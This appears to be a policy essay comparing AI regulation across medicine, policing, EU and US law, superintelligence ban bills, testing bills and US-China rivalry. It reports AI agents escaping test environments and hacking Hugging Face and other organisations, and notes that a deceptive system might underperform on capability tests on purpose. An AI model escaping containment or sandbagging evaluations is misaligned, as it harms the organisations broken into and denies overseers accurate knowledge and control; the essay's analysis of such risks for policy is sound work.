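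Human review becomes lighter in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample. The system gains autonomy as evidence accumulates, but its range of tasks stays fixed. The arrangement does not require the underlying model to be narrow.

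The evidence is useful because the task is fixed. If reviewers found no serious error among the first 100 patients, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit would be about 0.6%. This assumes that reviewers recognise serious errors and that later patients resemble earlier ones. A hundred good answers from a general chatbot, on subjects from acne to tax, would be much weaker evidence about its next acne prescription.

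### Government access before release

The US government has also begun to examine the most advanced general models before companies release them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to these models up to 30 days early. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls (laws on sending sensitive technology abroad) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. Companies can decline to cooperate, but they now know that officials can take a model off the market.

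The comparison with a licence fairly describes the government's power, but a licence normally has published conditions. A company that applies to the FDA knows which use it has to support with evidence. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Developers of leading models therefore have no public standard to meet, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating competitors equally.

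### The same advice from three products

Suppose someone photographs a dark mole and gets the same advice from three products, which is to see a dermatologist this week because it could be melanoma. The first is an app with its own specialised model, the second is an app that a start-up built on a general model, and the third is a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims for it.

| Product | United States | European Union |
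|---|---|---|
| Mole app with a specialised model | The maker must show the FDA that the app is safe and effective for checking moles | The maker must satisfy an independent body under medical-device law, and meet the high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Mole app built on a general model | The start-up must show the same | The start-up must show the same; the model's developer must give it technical documentation |
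| General chatbot | Nobody has to prove before release that the advice is accurate | The developer must document the model and, above 10²⁵ operations, test it for systemic risks; nobody has to prove that it can assess moles |

The two apps face the same burden, although only one contains a specialised model. That burden will grow in Europe because the AI Act's duties apply in addition to medical-device law, as Eglovitch (2026) explains in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

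The Commission's draft on broadly marketed systems probably wouldn't change the result for the chatbot. The draft could make a general system high-risk for hiring or credit, which are on the Annex III list. But to be high-risk when it assesses moles, the chatbot would first have to count as a medical device, and according to the draft, the AI Act does not extend product laws to new products.

The maker of a purpose-built device has to produce evidence before its first sale, but with a chatbot, the first person who has to produce evidence may be a patient injured by wrong advice. In the United States, that patient would generally have to show in court that the product was defective or its developer careless. New EU liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured user would have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness.

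### Why a defined task is easier to audit

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) explains why regulators can require more of a system with one job. Relins and Birks study policing, where an error can deprive someone of their liberty. To build a program that predicts reoffending, developers must first decide what counts as a correct prediction and collect past cases with known outcomes. Anyone with those cases can then measure how often the program is wrong.

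They can also measure bias. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups, none of whom reoffended. If the program wrongly flagged 100 people in one group and 200 in the other, its false-alarm rates are 10% and 20%. The gap is easy to state and challenge, and developers can try to reduce it.

A general model that summarises police reports has no such list of correct answers. Many different summaries of one incident can be accurate, and a summary can mislead through what it leaves out, even if every sentence is true. Bias may appear as a choice of words, as in Relins and Birks' example of a model that calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" where it would call another's "distressed". Finding such bias takes careful reading, which is impractical across thousands of summaries.

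Relins and Birks doubt that human review solves the problem. An officer can weigh a risk score against other facts, but can find the errors in a finished analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out again, which uses up the time the AI was meant to save. They therefore recommend narrow tools wherever practical, and a pause on operational use of general models in policing until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks.

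Relins and Birks want these rules to depend on the model, so that a general model confined to one job would still count as general. This seems too strict for jobs with fixed answers. Auditors need a defined task, and a general model can have one. They could give it the same 2,000 cases and calculate the same two error rates.

Two other arguments for the stricter rule are stronger. An update to the underlying model may change its behaviour and make the old results unreliable. Also, developers have to define success before they can build a narrow predictor, whereas a police force can start using a general model by writing a prompt and never measure anything. Narrow systems can still be badly biased, as Relins and Birks acknowledge, but they have the advantage that auditors have been able to demonstrate the bias.

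The Digital Omnibus requires organisations that assess high-risk AI to specify which technologies they are competent to examine. It has separate codes for programs that process images, for generative AI and for agents. An organisation competent to assess a skin-image classifier therefore won't automatically be considered competent to assess a general agent that does the same job.

### The argument against technical proxies

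If nobody can test a general model for every use, a regulator might rely on something easy to count, such as the number of operations used to train it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue against such proxies because rules based on them are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". One model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. Only technical features, such as the model's size and computing, stay the same across these uses, and they reveal little about any particular harm.

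A compute threshold may also miss a program that uses little compute to spread misinformation, yet cover a harmless climate model that needs a lot. Unlike a cap on all large AI systems, the EU's threshold avoids the second problem because it applies only to general-purpose models.

Companies may also switch to a technique the rules don't cover without reducing the danger. Wang and colleagues compare this with European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers instead used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, a method that may be no safer. An AI developer near a threshold for training compute could similarly stay below it by using less computing power in training and more each time the model answers.

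Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses, their consequences and the other steps that lead to harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory as well as information, so governments can screen orders for dangerous materials whatever AI the person used. They accept technical proxies only if use-based rules are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

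The EU threshold arguably meets these conditions for catastrophic risks. Intended purpose is a poor basis for classifying these risks, because someone using a chatbot to build a weapon would not declare that purpose, and a model that escaped human control would have none. Crossing the threshold leads to testing and reporting instead of a ban, so the main burden of including a harmless model is the money its developer spends on compliance. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and the Commission can make it less likely by individually designating models below the threshold.

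A regulator can also aim at one harm across all systems. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned the sale of AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers apps made for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The rule doesn't depend on a count of operations or on a provider declaring a use. It works because the harm is easy to describe; bad medical advice and loss of control are much harder to describe.

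### Which way the rules push

In medicine today, use-based rules burden specialised products most because regulators identify a system's uses from its developer's claims. Suppose it costs $5 million to prove that a system is fit for one regulated purpose. The developer of a specialised product would pay $5 million. The developer of a general system that people use for 100 such purposes would pay $500 million if it had to prove them all, but pays nothing if it claims none. Rules based on what people actually do with a system would therefore favour specialised products.

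Current rules discourage companies from making medical claims more than from building general models. A company that wants to offer health advice to the public with the least regulatory burden can build a general chatbot and say that it is not for diagnosis. A company that accepts the greater burden can advertise its product for diagnosis and show hospitals and insurers evidence that a regulator has examined. Those advantages matter most when the buyer is an institution, and least when a patient is choosing between a cleared app and a chatbot already on their phone.

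It is harder to argue that model-based rules restrain general AI. The EU duties don't apply to specialised systems, which gives those systems a small relative advantage, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. But documentation and risk testing cost little compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. A serious risk that a developer can't reduce might delay a release, though the Act sets no maximum for capability, generality or autonomy.

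The US government's intervention against Anthropic, which lasted 19 days, was more forceful because it took two leading models off the market. An early-access period of up to 30 days may reveal a dangerous flaw, but it gives a company little reason to build a narrower model, especially as nobody outside the process knows whether such a model would get easier treatment.

The largest scheduled change is in the EU, where from December 2027 a provider that markets a general system for all uses may have to meet the high-risk duties for hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses. This depends on the Commission keeping its draft interpretation and the courts accepting it. If so, providers could save money by actually excluding those uses, and specialised firms would compete on more equal terms in those markets.

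## Bills to ban superintelligence and permit other AI

Current laws don't stop companies from building a superintelligence. In September 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain introduced bills that would ban it while leaving most other AI legal. Such a law is hard to write because its drafters have to describe a system nobody has built, in words that don't also describe a protein predictor or a chatbot.

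### The break-ins of summer 2026

Both bills followed a summer in which AI agents got out of control during tests. In July, an OpenAI agent being tested for hacking skills escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Meta acknowledged a similar break-in, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to the Anthropic and Meta cases, but the models did the hacking themselves.

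None of these models was a superintelligence, so a ban on systems that surpass people at most things would not have covered them. This helps explain why the US bill also bans systems with particular dangerous abilities.

### What the US bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September. The table draws on *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and on Del Schlangen's account of the bill in the magazine Reason.

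| Part of the bill | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Systems that surpass people in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| Precursor ban | Systems with any one of six listed traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy them |
| Pause | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Development stops until a new department has set rules |
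| Charters | Companies that build or sell such systems after the pause | They need the department's permission to operate |

The bill calls the six traits "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning they "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

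The pause starts at the same number of operations as the EU's rules on systemic risk, but a developer that reached that threshold would have to stop, not just test and report. The threshold is low enough to cover new models the size of GPT-4, and Aguirre's proposed cap is 100 times higher.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the law could shorten it by approving weak rules.

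After the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing one. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could forfeit assets, or the government could force them to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

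### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

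The bill's first version was closer to a ban on AGI, because it would have outlawed a system that only matched a well-educated adult, the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president thought the model might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the first version would have banned GPT-6 Astra.

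The later wording allows a system that equals people without surpassing them, but few systems may fit that description. AI abilities develop unevenly, so by the time a system matches people in its weakest areas, it will probably be far ahead of them in most others.

Neither description specifies which people the system must surpass. Suppose a system beats the typical adult in 15 of the 20 domains a regulator tests, but beats the leading experts in only four. The ban would cover the system if "human" means a typical adult, but not if it means a leading expert. The result also depends on how the regulator divides the domains. Counting algebra, geometry and statistics separately but all office work as one domain would make a model that is good at mathematics look much more general.

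The words about easy modification mattered because a test of the product as sold would miss the effect of tools that a developer added later or safeguards that a user removed. The sponsors' later press release leaves these words out of its definition. Under that definition, a court would have to decide whether a system's capabilities include what it could do after a small change.

### A British definition based on harm

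Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. Under the definition in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The definition doesn't refer to human intelligence, so nobody would have to decide which humans to compare the system with, or in which domains.

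The British bill also restricts "precursors", but it uses the word for resources or inputs that could contribute to building a superintelligence, whereas the US bill uses it for traits of a system that already exists. Large clusters of AI chips would be an obvious candidate under the British definition. That definition would let the government act before a dangerous system existed, but it could also restrict chips that a company wanted for weather forecasts.

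Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces rather than the government. Such bills get little debating time and rarely become law without government support. Parliament scheduled its second reading, when MPs first debate its general principles, for Friday 13 November.

### Four systems under both bills

The table applies the bills' definitions to particular systems to show where they would be too broad or too narrow. No court or regulator has interpreted either bill, so the answers are estimates based on the wording.

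| System | Surpasses people in most domains (US) | Has a precursor trait (US) | Could defeat human authorities (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | Possibly, if it helps to design a biological weapon | No |
| Chess engine | No | No | No |
| General agent (GPT-6 Astra) | Probably not yet | Yes | Arguable |
| Narrow program with superhuman hacking skill | No | Yes | Possibly |

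The chess engine is legal under every definition, but a poker program might not be, because it bluffs, and deceiving people is one of the traits in the US definition. Nobody intends to ban poker programs, but a court would have to find a reason to exclude them from the ban.

Whether the US bill would ban the protein predictor depends on what counts as helping someone design a weapon. Biologists use these systems to understand diseases, but a criminal could use one to study a toxin. The drug-design program that Urbina and colleagues redirected towards nerve agents is an even clearer example of a system that could help. If any help counts, the bill would ban some of the specialised systems that advocates of Tool AI most want to keep. If a system must greatly increase what a person could do without it, most of them would remain legal.

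Astra beats nearly everyone at mathematics and hacking, but it completed only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. It probably doesn't surpass people in most domains, at least if "people" means professionals. Its abilities to hack and to speed up AI research are precursor traits. Whether the British bill covers Astra would depend on how much damage officials thought it could do. Breaking into Hugging Face meant getting round a company's controls, which is much easier than defeating a government. But the definition covers what a system "can" do, without specifying how likely it must be, so officials could reasonably disagree.

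The two bills differ most in how they treat the hacking program. It is far too narrow to meet the first US definition, although it might be more dangerous than most general models, and only the list of traits would make it illegal. Under the British bill, a program that could shut down military communications might legally be a superintelligence even if it couldn't do ordinary tasks such as writing a letter. That is a strange use of the word, but it makes sense in a security law. Defenders also want such programs so they can find flaws before criminals do, and a ban on possession would deprive them of these programs unless the final law made an exception.

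Definitions based on harm could be too narrow in practice because somebody has to show that a system is capable of the harm. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could overpower a state, and a deceptive system might do badly in the test on purpose. The second half of the US definition, which covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity, has the same weakness.

The pause is easier to apply than any of these definitions, because a developer can count operations. It wouldn't affect AlphaFold or a small hacking program. But firms that build medical or financial products on general models wouldn't get better models during the pause, though they might still be able to adapt existing ones. A doctor who works with an AI assistant would also have to wait for a better assistant. The pause would therefore slow down specialised AI and human–machine teams as well as the pursuit of superintelligence.

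### Objections and replies

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the US bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The bill partly targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, but it uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

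Schlangen is right about the wording, though the sponsors may not regard the result as a mistake. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous AI abilities, including developing new AI in place of people. In Roll Call, he stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. Both statements can be true, because weaker chatbots and most specialised systems would stay legal, while customers would probably lose the strongest programming agents.

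The bill also lets the new department supervise the removal of a dangerous ability. The filtering experiments suggest this could work for knowledge of viruses. It would be much harder for AI research, because much of that research is ordinary programming. A model that couldn't speed up AI research might be of little use to any programmer.

Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, before it has harmed anyone. Governments already do this with nerve agents, which are illegal to possess even unused. But chemists can test whether a substance is a nerve agent, while no test can establish whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence. A vague rule that carries prison for recklessness would push companies to abandon some products that were probably legal.

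ControlAI's case for acting early is that companies' own safeguards are failing. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, points out that OpenAI admitted it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. The sponsors make a similar complaint in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), which says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause development if their technology outgrew their ability to keep it safe, and that none had taken meaningful steps to honour the promise. These are good reasons not to rely on companies to police themselves, but they support compulsory government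 testing at least as strongly as they support a ban.

Another objection is that a ban would sacrifice too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and an authoritarian state might build it first. Casar expects AI to bring "medical breakthroughs" under the bill. The permanent ban would sacrifice only the benefits that lesser systems can't provide, and nobody knows how large those are. The pause would also delay useful general models that are nowhere near superintelligence, and it would do more harm with every month the department took to write its rules.

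Some people who work on AI accept that trade-off. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including an engineer who thinks the present course will most likely end in catastrophe for humanity. But even some AI safety campaigners have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit, but called for "a more measured approach".

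### Amodei's plan for slowing down

On 30 November Amodei published an outline of a law that would slow AI without banning any kind of system. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main elements:

- Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
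- Outside evaluators work inside companies with almost the same access as employees.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
- Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

The waiting period would matter more as AI research got faster. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each new model and can make no progress on the next one during a 90-day wait. Each generation then takes 270 days, so the company produces about 1.4 a year instead of two. If AI reduced the building time to 30 days, the company could produce 12 generations a year without the rule and only three with it. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. The rule does not limit how much better each new model may be.

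Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and that AI too powerful to control should be illegal. Amodei also described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken, such as delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A delay of that length puts a company at some disadvantage, but the company can end it whenever a competitor gets too close.

### Three bills on testing and licensing

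Three other proposals in Congress would give the government power over dangerous models without defining superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a system for evaluating advanced AI and a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Limits on AI that does AI research |
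|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The government can block models that fail its safety standards | The regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing a model | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | No direct limit |

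The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the aims of the ban. It would let the government's AI testing centre require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. The government could use that power against a company that let an AI design its successors unsupervised, without making it illegal to own a model that is good at programming. The act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face.

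The act's main weakness is its timing. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that AI could begin doing essentially all the work of developing its successors as early as summer 2027.

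The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the politics have changed. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it grew out of a June 2026 package that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. In the process, it lost the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

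A company that passed every test under any of these bills could build superintelligence. The bills apply to the most advanced general models, so they would put few burdens on specialised systems. Their effect on the pursuit of superintelligence would depend on how strict the standards were. If a regulator demanded proof that people could control a system, and no company could supply it, the bill would in effect ban superintelligence.

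California may act before Congress does. Wiblin describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that would let the state shut down a model in an emergency and limit how much computing power a company may devote to having AI do AI research. Such a limit would apply to an activity, whereas the US ban on precursors applies to a system. A developer could use a model to write hospital software without breaching the limit, but would breach it by devoting too much computing power to having the same model build its successor. It would be hard to distinguish AI research done by AI from research in which people use AI as a tool, since an engineer who asks an agent to run 100 experiments is doing some of both. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to carry the plan forward.

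### Prospects in the new Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in November, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. The sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will be friendlier to the bill because Democrats will control both houses. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won.

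President Trump is the main obstacle. He told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he has called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, which is 290 in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republicans to join them, and Wiblin thinks strict rules do not quite have enough votes.

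Casar has begun to promote a "skinny bill", which he described in an interview released on 11 November. It would restrict only recursive self-improvement until people have better control of it, and he thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would drop most of the definitions that make the full ban hard to apply. But when the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, which doesn't define recursive self-improvement.

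The evaluation bills have better prospects. The SAFE AI Act already has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who emphasises clear rules and outside checks (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Commerce Committee in the new Senate, published a framework in October built on federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A law requiring audits would be much closer than a ban to what the administration already does, so Trump would have less reason to veto it.

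## International rivalry and past cases of restraint

A law against superintelligence in either the United States or China would not bind the other country. Opponents of limits often argue that a country that holds back alone gives its rival the lead. Some add that nobody can stop a profitable technology. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, helps test the first argument, and history helps test the second.

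### Why a country might build what it fears

Suppose countries A and B each choose between building general AI and stopping at tools. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Choices | No risk of losing control | 20% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only A builds | 10, 0 | 4, −4 |
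| Only B builds | 0, 10 | −4, 4 |
| Both build | 3, 3 | −1.6, −1.6 |

Without the risk, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. Building gives A 10 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Losing control of a general AI could harm both countries, whichever of them built it. Suppose the disaster costs each country 20 and has probability p if anyone builds. Building alone is then worth

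10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

which is less than 6 if p is above about 13%. At 20% it is worth only 4, so neither country gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. But a race is stable too. If B builds, A gets −4 by holding back and −1.6 by building, because A bears the risk either way. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 55% likely to do the same.

If a second project added an independent 20% risk, the chance of disaster with two projects would be 36%, and each country would get about −5.3 from a race. Each country would then do better by holding back, even if its rival was building.

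Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. Hunt also cites Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Someone with that view might still race if others didn't pause.

The result also depends on how much leaders think winning is worth. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in September, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. If building alone were worth 30 instead of 10, mutual restraint would be stable only if the risk of disaster were at least 48%. Leaders act on their own estimates of that risk, so if one government thinks it is 20% and the other thinks it is zero, the second still has a reason to break the agreement.

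### What verification adds

Verification, meaning checks that each side is keeping its promise, makes it easier for a country to trust its rival. It also makes cheating less attractive. Suppose both governments put the risk at only 5%. Building alone is then worth 8.5, so each is tempted to cheat. Now suppose inspectors have a probability d of finding a secret project early enough for the other country to start building too, which would reduce the cheater's payoff to 1.85. The expected payoff from cheating is

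8.5(1 − d) + 1.85d

which is less than 6 if d is above about 38%. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but they do have to catch it early. A country with a long lead has less to fear from discovery, because its rival may not be able to catch up.

### Whether the leader can slow down alone

The payoff table assumes that B can build general AI whatever A does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. They follow it partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. They can also use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

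If American companies held back their new models for six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. The leading American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, so they could give up much of it and stay ahead.

This weakens the argument that any American restraint would put China ahead, but it doesn't support a permanent halt by one country. A leader that stopped would eventually lose its lead, however slowly its rival moved. The estimates also rest on little evidence. Distillation may matter less in future. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways round them.

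### The American position

On 22 September 2026, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence. In the same speech, he announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Common Dreams notes that he seemed unaware that the word already had a technical meaning. His promise is therefore better read as support for AI in general than as a plan to build superintelligence in the technical sense.

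Trump was clearer about international limits, which he called a "globalist scheme". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had just asked governments to prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Leaders of more than 20 countries had also called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China signed that appeal, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*.

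Two days after the speech, Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel to warn each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

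The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

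These arrangements may prevent an accident from turning into a war, and regular contact could build some trust. But they don't limit what either country may build, and they give neither country a way to discover a secret project.

### China's position and "AI Plus"

Xi said at the White House that AI development should always be "under human control" (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*), and repeated the point in Shenzhen. His wording is more cautious than Trump's, but it would still allow China to build a superintelligence it believed it could control. Xi also said in July that no single country should dominate AI, which is as much a reason for China to catch up as for both countries to slow down.

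China's main domestic policy is to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It has three target dates:

| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70% penetration of AI agents and new smart devices |
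| 2030 | More than 90% |
| 2035 | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that China's government didn't explain how to measure AI penetration, and recent figures differ widely. China's planning agency says AI has reached more than 80% penetration in key industries, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The industry ministry says just over 30% of large industrial firms use it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Both figures could be correct if they measure different things, but they don't show whether China is close to its 2027 target.

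Many observers conclude that China cares more about useful applications than about AGI. The policy supports this reading, since it never sets AGI as a goal, and the planning agency's priorities include mining, work at heights and disaster response. China has also opened more than 30 centres where companies can try out AI for particular industries. If China's leaders expect to gain mostly from using AI widely, being first to build AGI is worth less to them, which makes restraint easier in the payoff example.

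The same policy also funds much of what a developer of AGI would need, including basic research on models, new architectures and very large computing clusters. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says the policy stops short of pursuing AGI but that its support for this work signals wider ambitions. The policy's public promoters include Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, who presented a programme about the policy for the People's Daily (People's Daily Online, *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy*, 2026).

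China's leading companies are more open about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba has since collected 151 million exchanges with American AI, concentrating on software engineering and long tasks. Those skills are useful to ordinary businesses, but they also help a company automate its AI research.

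China therefore seems to be doing both. Its government emphasises applications, while its best laboratories pursue AGI with some of the same public support and far fewer chips than their American competitors. Spreading AI doesn't require specialised models, since many of the agents counted towards the 2027 target could run on general ones.

### Technologies that people have given up

AI Impacts, the research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2023, has also collected cases of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people didn't pursue, or pursued much less than they could have, despite apparently strong reasons to do so. Its case studies include nuclear power. A case is informative only if people gave up something valuable, because abandoning a technology that doesn't work takes no restraint.

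**Editing human embryos.** Editing an embryo's DNA can change every cell of the resulting child, and the child can pass on the changes. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. There are no international inspectors, but national authorities license fertility clinics, and scientists depend on journals, funders and colleagues, most of whom would refuse to help with such a pregnancy.

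These checks failed to stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who edited the embryos of twin girls born in 2018. A journalist found records of the experiment only after the birth, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. The prohibition has otherwise largely held, partly because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead have several embryos tested and choose one without the disease. The prohibition may not last, since American start-ups raised money in 2025 to research embryo editing.

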